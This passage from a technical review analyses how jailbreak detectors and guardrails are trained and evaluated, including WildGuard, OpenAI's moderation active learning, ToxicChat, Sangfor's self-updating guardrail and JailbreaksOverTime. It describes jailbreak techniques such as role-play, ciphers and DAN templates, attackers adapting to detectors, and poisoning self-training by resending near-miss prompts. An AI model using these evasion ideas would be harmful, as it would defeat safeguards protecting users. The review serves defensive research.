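| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful examples only, both kinds | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

Training on direct requests gave little protection against jailbreaks. Training on jailbreaks helped with direct requests, but a fifth of direct requests still got through. Kaushik and colleagues' trial had a similar result for question answering. A developer whose users mostly make direct requests would be making a mistake by collecting only jailbreaks.

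Without the harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Its refusal rate on ordinary harmless questions that contain alarming words rose only from 8.8% to 10.0%, so a developer who tested only on ordinary questions could easily miss the problem.

The harmless examples also seem to have improved defence against attacks from other sources. Leaving them out raised the success rate of the Do Anything Now templates from 14.0% to 36.7%, and from 16.0% to 44.3% when the model trained on jailbreaks alone. This is likely because a model trained without harmless look-alikes can learn to refuse anything that resembles GPT-4's or Mixtral's rewriting, which doesn't protect it against templates written by people. The training sets without harmless examples also seem to have been smaller, which could explain part of the difference.

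None of the safety tests used a complete attack exactly as a user sent it. The new WildJailbreak attacks came from the same process as the training data, so the 1.7% success rate mostly shows that the model had learned to handle WildTeaming's own output. The Do Anything Now test was the closest to real misuse because people wrote its templates, but the researchers filled them with requests from HarmBench. Attacks in that test succeeded about eight times as often as the new WildJailbreak attacks. That was still a good result, since a model trained on other public safety data, including some from the Do Anything Now collection, failed 27.3% of the time.

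Jiang and colleagues had 16,854 real prompts and could have held some back for testing. They acknowledge that WildJailbreak's prompts "do not fully resemble in-the-wild user queries by forms and content".

### Real prompts and later guardrails

Rao and colleagues provide the best evidence that this difference matters. They trained WildGuard, an open guardrail, on 86,759 items, many of which they had made with WildTeaming. Only 1,888 of the items, about 2%, were real prompts from the two chat logs, and half of those were harmful. When the researchers retrained WildGuard without the real prompts, its score for spotting harmful prompts fell by only 0.2 points on their own test, built from synthetic prompts, but by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages. A developer who used only the synthetic test would have concluded that the real prompts were hardly worth including.

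ToxicChat's messages came from a public demo of Vicuna, which also supplied part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The 1,888 real prompts in WildGuard's training data may therefore have prepared it for that site's users in particular. Even so, WildGuard scored 70.8 on ToxicChat and 98.9 on HarmBench, while GPT-4 scored 68.3 and 100. Different definitions of harm may explain some of the gap, but the real messages were clearly harder for both models to classify.

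Other developers soon adopted the data. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, includes WildJailbreak and WildGuard's training data among its safety examples. Removing the safety examples lowered the model's safety scores and left most of its other skills about the same. Chang and colleagues used the same recipe for their models and dropped some benchmark prompts from their test because the training data already contained them.

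Such overlap can also be harder to spot. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, a guardrail trained on WildGuard's data and tested on WildJailbreak. WildTeaming produced the jailbreaks in both sets, although ARBITER's developers call the test out-of-domain. The result shows how well ARBITER handles new examples of a familiar kind of jailbreak, but not whether it can handle attacks from another source.

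*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. A detector based on Llama 3.1 8B had a 99.6% chance of scoring a random attack above a random harmless prompt when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and a 91.2% chance when the test dataset was left out of training. When WildJailbreak was left out, the detector classified 78.6% of that dataset's prompts correctly. About 91% of those prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would have been more accurate.

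Fomin found that a simple classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a detector can do well by recognising a prompt's source without learning much about attacks. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap. He also warns that leaving out one dataset understates the problem when another in the collection was made with the same method, as with ARBITER's two datasets.

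*Trust The Typical* (2026) makes this shortcut even easier to take. It tested a detector on WildGuard's data but counted every jailbreak-style prompt as harmful, including those labelled harmless, and took its safe prompts from other datasets. The detector outscored WildGuard on this test, but it was marked correct for flagging the harmless look-alikes that Jiang and colleagues had added to prevent over-refusal.

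There is less evidence on newer attacks, but it supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guardrails, including WildGuard, on public benchmarks and on novel attacks. All ten did worse on the novel attacks, by at least 6.5 points. Some of the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts, which would have inflated their benchmark scores.

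Repeating the mining on more recent logs could help keep up with newer attacks. WildChat has grown to 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its later traffic, much of which doesn't look like conversation. That study used only the data from before September 2024. Anyone mining the later months for tactics would first have to separate what people wrote from what scripts sent.

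## Guardrails that learn from production traffic

A company that runs an AI service can continually sample its own traffic and train its guardrail on what it finds, rather than wait for a public chat log. But people have to label the samples, nearly all of which are harmless.

### Choosing what to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early version of the moderation tool that Jiang and colleagues later used to search chat logs. This early version is a classifier that scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, annotators would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 about self-harm, and nearly 600,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

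OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps decide which examples people label next. In each round, the company drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every item with the latest model. It then picked items for labelling in three ways:

- at random from the whole sample, so that some of the data kept the proportions of the traffic;
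- at random from the items that scored above a threshold in some category, which were probably harmful;
- by taking the items with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples, then added about 2,000 of 500,000 production samples in each of three rounds. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category.

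The gain ranged from 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples, depending on the category. The largest gain was for hateful threats, which rose from 0.03% of samples to 0.67%. If those percentages cover all 6,000 or so samples, they represent about 2 and 40 examples, so the true gain could easily be half or twice as large.

Because the gains differed, active learning also changed the mix of harms, though only moderately. Sexual content involving minors and extremely graphic violence were about equally common in the random sample, at 0.24% and 0.25%. In the sample chosen by active learning, they made up 2.4% and 4.3%. The mix within each category may be more distorted, since the model is more likely to select, for example, the kinds of hate speech it already recognises.

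Some kinds of harmful content were too rare in the traffic for any selection method to supply. Before it had labelled traffic, OpenAI had GPT-3 write examples of self-harm to train the first version, and it later generated more for categories that stayed rare after several rounds. Staff red-teamed each new version before release and found mistakes that the training data had caused. One version gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" also raised the score, even when it described a cat. OpenAI corrected such errors with synthetic sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object.

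The researchers also measured what each data source contributed by testing on production traffic. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the proportion of harmful items in the test set.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual content | Violence |
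|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.698 | 0.490 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.726 | 0.532 |
| The same plus 60,000 production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.943 | 0.640 |

The production examples helped much more than a slightly larger number of synthetic ones. The self-harm column overstates the difference, because OpenAI had written the synthetic sentences mainly to correct mistakes about hate. But even for hate, the production examples added 0.29 and the synthetic ones 0.13. In a separate test, OpenAI generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and assumed that each matched the label in the prompt used to generate it. Adding them made the classifier worse.

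OpenAI still uses this approach. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data for the tool's successor as a combination of real data with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic data.

### Correcting for the selection

Active learning produces an unrepresentative sample on purpose. As Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, explain, a model's average error on such a sample is a biased estimate of its average error on the population, so training on it minimises the wrong quantity. They correct this with weights. Suppose a developer picks M examples, one at a time, from a pool of N, and that the example picked at step m had probability q of being chosen at that step. Its weight is

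v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

With random choice, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the number of picks, v is close to 1/(N × q), so an example that was 20 times as likely to be picked as under random choice gets a weight of about 1/20.

This is importance weighting again, but the developer has information that a red team lacks. The pool is a random sample of the traffic, and the developer sets q and can record it. OpenAI's random draw also gives every item in the pool some chance of selection, which importance weighting requires.

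Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved estimates of a model's error and helped train simple models such as linear regression. For neural networks, correcting the bias during training often had no effect or made them worse, apparently because the bias helped the networks generalise. A developer could reasonably train a guardrail on the selected examples unweighted and use the weights only to estimate how many attacks it misses.

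Attacks that the model confidently scores as harmless remain a problem because only the random draw can pick them, and it finds them no more often than they occur in traffic. If a third of the 2,000 labels in each round go to random samples, an attack of this type that makes up 1 prompt in 10,000 would turn up about once in 15 rounds.

A dataset collected this way is also tied to the model that selected it. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, chose examples with one kind of model and trained another on them. A neural network trained on film reviews reached 67.2% accuracy with random examples and 65.1% with the same number chosen by an older type of classifier. Other pairings did slightly better than with random examples, but there was no reliable pattern. This is probably a minor concern for current guardrails. *On Dataset Transferability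 in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) reports that such datasets generally transfer well between transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The film reviews were also half positive and half negative, whereas in moderation the main benefit of selection is finding many more harmful examples, which any model can learn from.

### Toxicity data from other sources

A developer without its own traffic might train on existing collections of toxic text. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works on chatbot users' messages. They labelled 10,166 opening messages that visitors sent to the Vicuna demo over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7% were toxic, and 1.75% were jailbreaks.

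Existing detectors missed most of the toxic messages and jailbreaks. OpenAI's moderation tool was correct for 84% of the messages it flagged, but it caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages and 10.5% of the jailbreaks. Perspective, a service for scoring online comments, caught 2.7% and 1.2%, respectively. OpenAI's tool was trained on production traffic from a different product, and its definition of harm differed from the researchers'. A lower threshold for flagging messages would also have caught more.

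To isolate the effect of the training data, Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on half of ToxicChat. They tested each version on the other half of ToxicChat and reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
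|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| HSTA | 22.6% | 15.9% | 18.6 | 7.9% |
| Jigsaw | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| All six combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

ConvAbuse was the best of the older datasets, probably because it records people abusing conversational systems and so most resembles the test data. Combining all six older datasets gave a lower F1 than using ConvAbuse alone. ToxiGen seems good at catching jailbreaks, but four out of five messages its classifier flagged were harmless. ToxicChat did best overall, even though it had only about 5,000 training messages and some of the other datasets were ten times as large.

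Part of its advantage comes from having the same people label the training and test data. The jailbreak figures depend on only about 90 test messages. If Vicuna's visitors shared jailbreaks as WildChat's users did, copies of the same prompt could have been in both the training and test data.

Much larger models now do better, but not by much. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 81.0 on ToxicChat when given a short written policy. It also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat OpenAI's open models that work from a policy.

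### Sangfor's self-updating guardrail

Labelling traffic by hand is slow, and new attacks keep appearing. Sangfor, the security company that monitored the traffic behind its own guardrail, has automated most of the work between noticing a failure and releasing a fix. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the system, which in April 2026 became the company's main way of updating the guardrail.

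Each round starts when staff confirm a new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Sangfor considers automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so staff collect them from customer reports, internal red-teaming, recent preprints and security forums. The evidence therefore mixes real misuse with attacks elicited in testing, although the company presents each round as a response to something that got through in live traffic.

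Customers are also the usual source for new categories of harm. A bank, for instance, might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling. To find categories that nobody has reported, the system gives each conversation x a novelty score,

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))),

where the sum runs over the 10 training examples x′ nearest to x, and φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means that a conversation is unlike anything in the training data. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples do when compared with one another. It then groups similar conversations and alerts staff once a group has 30 members. Staff decide whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

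The 30-member rule spares staff from reviewing every unusual conversation, but it also makes the search slow to detect very rare misuse. A type of attack that occurs once in 50,000 conversations would form a group only after about 1.5 million conversations. An attacker who uses a technique only a few times would never trigger an alert.

Once staff have confirmed a threat, language models write about 4,000 synthetic examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the models work out rewriting rules from the evidence and apply these to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. They disguise harmless requests in the same way, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to treat the disguise itself as harmful. For a new category, the models imitate the examples and write harmless texts on the same subject. One harmful example advises turning on an exhaust fan during a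 gas leak, which could ignite the gas, while the matching harmless example advises opening the windows and leaving.

The deployed guardrail then classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail misclassifies it even once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. Sangfor keeps all the hard examples. It also adds easy ones, up to half as many as the hard ones for the label that the guardrail handles better and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

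The training mix therefore depends on the guardrail's mistakes, not on how common each kind of request is in the traffic. With role-play, the original guardrail caught 97% of the attacks but also blocked 67% of the harmless requests, so it mainly erred by blocking too much. The published set sizes imply that about 62% of the role-play examples Sangfor kept were harmless. With gambling, the guardrail caught only 43% of the harmful requests, and most of the hard examples were harmful.

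Rebalancing mainly reduces the amount of training data needed. On gambling, F1 was 98.6 with the selected examples and 97.3 with all 4,000, and on role-play the two scores were equal. Keeping only the hard examples lowered F1 to about 90 on both.

Concentrating on hard examples can also go wrong, because mislabelled examples look hard too. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail built at Apple. The team rewarded a generator for writing examples that were hard for the classifier, and the generator learned to write unsafe text for the "safe" label and vice versa. When choosing hard examples, the team now first discards the 20% with the largest errors. Sangfor instead uses a model to check every label against the boundary that staff drew for the relevant threat.

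#### Results

The table gives F1 scores on test sets for the six threats that Sangfor chose to report. The last column shows the best of eight guardrails from other developers that don't update themselves.

| Threat | Original guardrail | After six rounds | Best of eight others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
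| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 |

A round took about 16 hours, or 24 when the guardrail needed an extra stage of training, and only about two of those hours were staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These figures count from when staff begin confirming a threat, so they exclude any time the threat went unnoticed.

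Over two months, the system closed 14 of 15 threats without a human taking over. The exception was an attack in a language that the generating models write poorly. The system releases a new version only if F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

Sangfor's staff and their academic partners ran the evaluation, selected the six threats and built the test sets, which they have released. The harmful test cases came from real traffic and excluded the examples used to start each round. The results are therefore good evidence that synthetic data based on about 30 examples can teach a guardrail to catch real attacks of the same kind, which Jiang and colleagues' tests of WildJailbreak could not show.

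The comparison with other guardrails is less convincing. Sangfor built the test sets largely around its own guardrail's mistakes, and its categories reflect the content rules its customers must follow. Other developers may never have trained their guardrails to flag a false claim about which country a city belongs to.

Three further test sets used published attack methods instead of Sangfor's traffic. They contain no harmless examples, so precision is always perfect and F1 is higher than recall. The final F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 correspond to recall of about 89%, 94% and 86%, up from 60%, 70% and 56%. These are large improvements, but on two of the three sets another developer's guardrail scored within a point of Sangfor's. Sangfor's guardrail had a clear lead only on the classical Chinese attacks.

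The final guardrail maintained its general performance. It scored between 76.8 and 94.7 on six public benchmarks, and no score was more than 0.3 points below the original version's.

The system repairs gaps quickly once someone has found them, but each round did little for threats it didn't target. After three rounds on other threats, the guardrail's F1 on gambling was still only 60.0, and it rose to 98.6 after the gambling round.

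### A thousand attacks from one

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a more extreme version of the same idea. The researchers gave a defence one successful attack from each of six published jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per method, spread evenly across different harmful requests. The researchers trained a guardrail, Llama Guard 2, on these imitations and ordinary messages from WildChat.

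Attack success fell by 99.6% for new attacks that used the same methods, averaged over three protected models. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions that the defence had never seen, such as a cipher attack with a different code. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time when the researchers used 1,000 imitations, compared with 12% when they filled the training set with copies of the one observed attack.

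Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly. But the researchers measured this on WildChat messages that remained after filters removed inappropriate content, so the test probably contained few harmless messages that resemble attacks. Jiang and colleagues saw needless refusals when they trained without such messages, so Sangfor's paired examples are a sensible precaution.

Expanding a few attacks in this way keeps the list of techniques but loses most of the information about how common each one is and what people use it for. Suppose a developer finds 100 attacks in its traffic, of which 95 use role-play and 5 use a cipher, and 80 of the 100 are role-play requests for sexual content. If it then generates 1,000 imitations of each technique, spread evenly over ten categories of harm, role-play falls from 95% of the attacks to 50%, and role-play requests for sexual content fall from 80%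 to 5%. Sangfor's system has much the same effect, because it requires every new jailbreak technique to appear across all ten of its harm categories.

This can help with training, because a guardrail trained on only five cipher attacks among 100 might learn little about them, and they could be the most harmful. A developer that keeps the original counts can later restore the proportions with importance weights.

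Weights cannot restore the variety within a technique, because every imitation is based on the same few examples. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 on the original methods but only about 15 on altered ones, which gives some idea of the loss. The researchers chose the alterations themselves, and people trying to get past the updated guardrail might find others that work better.

The imitations are also a poor basis for measuring how often attacks get through because, like rewordings of one template, they are not independent. If the correlation between their results is 0.1, 1,000 imitations of one attack give only about as much information as 10 independent attacks. A random sample of labelled traffic, like the one OpenAI kept, gives a much better measurement.

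Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first attack. All the "observed" attacks in the experiment came from published programs, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a developer would spot a new one in use. Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties and monitoring, and think these will work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. They also expect rapid response to work better when each failure does little harm. If a single answer could cause a catastrophe, the first successful attack may do the damage before the developer can respond.

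## Detecting jailbreaks as they change over ten months

A developer can train on a new attack only after someone notices it, so it matters how fast attacks change and whether a detector can keep up unaided. *JailbreaksOverTime*, by Julien Piet and colleagues, tests two methods for keeping up, using the same data for both. In the passive method, a detector retrains each week on incoming prompts, using its own classifications as labels. In the active method, a program takes a suspicious prompt from the traffic and tests whether that prompt also gets a model to comply with other harmful requests.

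### A partly simulated record

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real user interactions from WildChat, but Piet and colleagues assembled most of the jailbreaks themselves, although they describe the whole dataset as real user interactions.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Each template has a gap for the payload. The researchers found 76 suitable templates in archived copies of the site. The copies don't show how often people used each template, so they simulated usage from the votes. For each day, they drew ten templates at random. About half the draws represented novices, who favour templates with the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The rest represented experienced users, who favour templates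 that are gaining votes fastest.

Another 900 or so come from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Only 72 of these already contained a harmful request. The researchers filled all the other templates with harmful requests from existing collections, including BeaverTails. They found the last 54 jailbreaks in WildChat while checking its supposedly harmless prompts. Those 54, about 1.4% of the total, are the only ones that certainly reached a chatbot in the form the dataset gives.

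The simulation affects how fast the attacks seem to change. Net votes accumulate, so a once-popular template keeps its lead long after people stop using it, and the novices' half of the draws changes slowly by design. But each template enters the simulation only on the day its net votes peaked, so it arrives more abruptly than it did in reality, which makes the attacks seem to change faster. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

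The researchers drew the payloads from the same pool for every month, so the payloads don't change over time. A detector that learned to recognise benchmark-style requests would therefore recognise them even in a new template. It could also learn to tell WildChat's prompts from the rest, since nearly all the harmless prompts and almost none of the jailbreaks come from WildChat. As with Fomin's detectors, this shortcut may well have inflated the scores.

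### How much a fixed detector loses

To measure the drift, Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. The detector was based on Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The rise is large in relative terms but is based on few attacks. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is roughly 20 jailbreaks, and many could be copies of a single template with different payloads. The 5.5% also comes from one training run. Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed an average of 4.2% across ten runs, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The data show that jailbreaks drifted, but only roughly how fast.

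A detector that still catches 94.5% of jailbreaks after nine months may not be good enough. Its misses are concentrated among new jailbreaks, and people share new templates because they work.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The passive method starts with a month of prompts labelled by people. After that, the researchers repeat three steps every week:

1. The current detector labels each of the week's prompts as a jailbreak or harmless.
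2. The researchers add the prompts to the training set and treat those labels as correct.
3. They retrain the detector on the whole set and use the new version for the following week.

This method, called self-training, reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3%, again with 0.1% of harmless prompts flagged. Retraining every week on correct labels for every prompt did no better. On this dataset, the detector kept up with nine months of changes in jailbreaks without further human labelling.

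The result depends on the set-up, however. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed when the detector flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Set-up | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month labelled, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| First week labelled, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| First week labelled, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
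| First week labelled, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| First month labelled, weekly retraining on the least certain half | 2.0% | 2.2% | not tested |
| First month labelled, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| First month labelled, most of the model frozen | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

Training on correct labels worked in every set-up the researchers tried. Self-training, which uses the detector's own labels, worked as well only in the first row. In the other six rows, it did worse than the fixed detector five times and better only with TinyLlama. The researchers ran most of these experiments only once, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. With one week of initial labels and a stricter threshold, which flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, weekly self-training helped a little, cutting misses from 4.5% to 2.7%.

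Self-training in the fifth row and OpenAI's active learning both select the prompts that the model is least certain about. OpenAI has people label these prompts, while in self-training the detector labels them itself, although they are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

### Why the change has to be gradual

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) explains how a detector can adapt to gradual change by learning only from its own verdicts. A good detector leaves a margin between its boundary and most of the examples on either side. If the examples move by less than the margin, the old detector still labels most of them correctly. Training on those labels moves the boundary to the middle of the new gap, which restores the margin before the next move. If the examples jump across the boundary, the old detector labels them wrongly and retraining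 reinforces the mistake.

Their main theorem, for simple linear classifiers, limits how much the error can grow in one round:

new error ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ/γ) × old error + other terms,

where ρ is the furthest that any example moves, γ is the margin, and the other terms cover unavoidable error and limited data. As ρ approaches γ, the limit goes to infinity and guarantees nothing. Even for small moves the factor is at least 2, so errors can compound. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the error keeps doubling every two rounds. At that rate, an initial error of 0.2% could reach 50% after 18 rounds.

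They also tested the method on school portraits taken between 1905 and 1973, training a classifier to tell male pupils from female ones. A classifier trained on the oldest photographs was 75% accurate on the newest. Self-training directly on the newest photographs raised this to 77%, while self-training on successively newer photographs raised it to 84%.

Self-training didn't help, though, when the researchers mixed in more and more images of the final kind, which changed the proportions gradually but not the images themselves. Drift in *JailbreaksOverTime* is largely of this type, because the JailbreakChat templates keep their wording while new ones arrive and each template's share rises and falls. A slow change in shares therefore doesn't fully explain why self-training worked there. More likely, most new templates were close enough to old ones for the existing detector to recognise them,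 perhaps helped by the familiar payloads.

### Errors that train the next detector

When a detector misses an attack, self-training adds the attack to the training set as an example of harmless use. The next version is more likely to label similar attacks as harmless too. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls this self-poisoning and describes it as a known problem when the data drift. Piet and colleagues saw little sign of it in their main experiment of about 40 rounds, but it would explain why self-training with one week of initial labels did worse as the gaps between rounds grew.

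Jailbreaks are also rarer in real use than in the dataset, where they make up about 17% of prompts, and this makes a detector's labels less reliable. On the dataset, a detector that misses 0.3% of jailbreaks and flags 0.1% of harmless prompts would label roughly 3,890 jailbreaks correctly and 20 harmless prompts wrongly, so more than 99% of its "jailbreak" labels would be right. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same detector would produce 997 correct "jailbreak" labels and 999 wrong ones per million prompts. Half of the jailbreak examples used to train the next detector would then be harmless, and nobody has tested whether self-training still works in that case.

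A developer can reduce both risks by having people check some of the labels. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a guardrail from Sangfor that also updates itself, but staff confirm each threat before a round of training starts. Checking a small random sample of labelled traffic would also reveal a rise in errors, although the sample would contain few jailbreaks.

### Testing whether a prompt unlocks other requests

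The active method needs no labelled jailbreaks. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works with many payloads, however it is worded. The program processes each prompt in three stages:

1. OpenAI's moderation tool checks the model's answer, and the program continues only if the answer is harmful.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, separates the template from the payload. It did this correctly in 95% of cases in a separate test.
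3. The program inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends the results to Mistral 7B, a small model. Each request concerns a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the program classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers helps to exclude prompts that aren't universal jailbreaks. For example, a long erotic story may lead the model to ignore the inserted request and continue the story. All ten answers would then be harmful in the same way, so they would count as one kind of harm.

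The method flagged 1% of harmless prompts and missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had obtained a harmful answer. The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the share it caught, but the share in the results table is 95.9%. The method missed 18.5% of all attempts, including those that obtained nothing harmful. The passive detector missed 0.2% of all attempts at the same false positive rate, so it did much better on familiar kinds of attack.

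The active method did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues tested both methods on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply. The dataset contained no attacks from either program.

| Attacks that obtained a harmful answer | Caught by active method | Caught by passive method |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

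Many of the remaining attacks got through because GPT-4o mini couldn't separate the payload from text that was partly nonsense. The test also used only 32 AutoDAN texts and 24 GCG texts, each combined with 50 payloads, so it covers much less variety than one would expect from 2,800 prompts.

The researchers propose using the active method to find attacks that the passive detector misses. They report that 57% of the jailbreaks the detector missed had obtained a harmful answer, and that the active method caught 75% of those. These percentages are consistent with a total of just seven missed jailbreaks, where four obtained a harmful answer and the active method caught three of those four. The detector's 0.2% miss rate after the first month also comes to about seven jailbreaks. The proposal is sensible, but the AutoDAN and GCG results are much better evidence for it than these few cases.

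The active method is designed to ignore jailbreaks that work for only one request, even though such a jailbreak is all that many misusers need. It relies on the moderation tool twice, so it can't find misuse that the tool has no category for. It also flags some plain harmful requests as jailbreaks, because Mistral sometimes answers them without any trick. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to alert analysts, not to label training data automatically.

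This kind of probing has an advantage over red-teaming for developers who want to know what real attackers are doing, because the templates come from users and the developers supply only the test requests. Developers can use it to show that an observed prompt is dangerous, but not to find attacks that nobody has sent.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

*JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get round it. That assumption fits the data, because people wrote the jailbreaks in 2023 to get past chatbots' own safety training. Once a company deploys a detector, users can see which prompts it blocks and reword them until one passes. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

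Retraining for ordinary drift may do little against attackers who adapt. In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that active learning restored much of the accuracy that detectors had lost over time, but adaptive attacks still succeeded at least 88.5% of the time.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that detects unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. Its developers tested it on successive waves of different jailbreak types, and it usually reached its best performance on a wave within two updates. Encoded text and prompts in Zulu took longer, and the slowest wave took 38 updates. None of the waves was a response to the guardrail, so the test doesn't measure how quickly attackers would find a new jailbreak after the guardrail adapted.

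Attackers could also exploit self-training. Someone who found a wording that the detector narrowly missed could send it many times, and each copy would enter the training set labeled harmless. Piet and colleagues did not test this.

Attackers may also wait. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a simple model in which using a jailbreak risks exposing it, while more capable models make it more valuable. If a jailbreak has a half-life of h months and its value grows by one unit every τ months, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

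2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

which is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from an estimate of how fast AI capabilities double. An attacker should then use a jailbreak with a half-life of three months almost at once, but keep one with a half-life of a year for about 13 months. The model contains no data on what attackers actually do. If some do behave this way, though, observed attacks would change slowly for a while and then suddenly when a more capable model came out, which is the pattern that self-training handles worst.

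### Conversations and agents

All the jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* fit in a single message. *MultiBreak* reports that prompts that look harmless on their own can become effective jailbreaks over several turns, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector must therefore consider the whole dialogue. No study appears to have followed multi-turn attacks over time, so nobody knows whether they change as slowly as single-message templates seem to.

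*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for change across many prompts instead of judging each one alone. The detector measures how unusual each new prompt would be for each of several known attack methods, then averages each method's scores over the last ten prompts. It raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method fits badly three times in a row.

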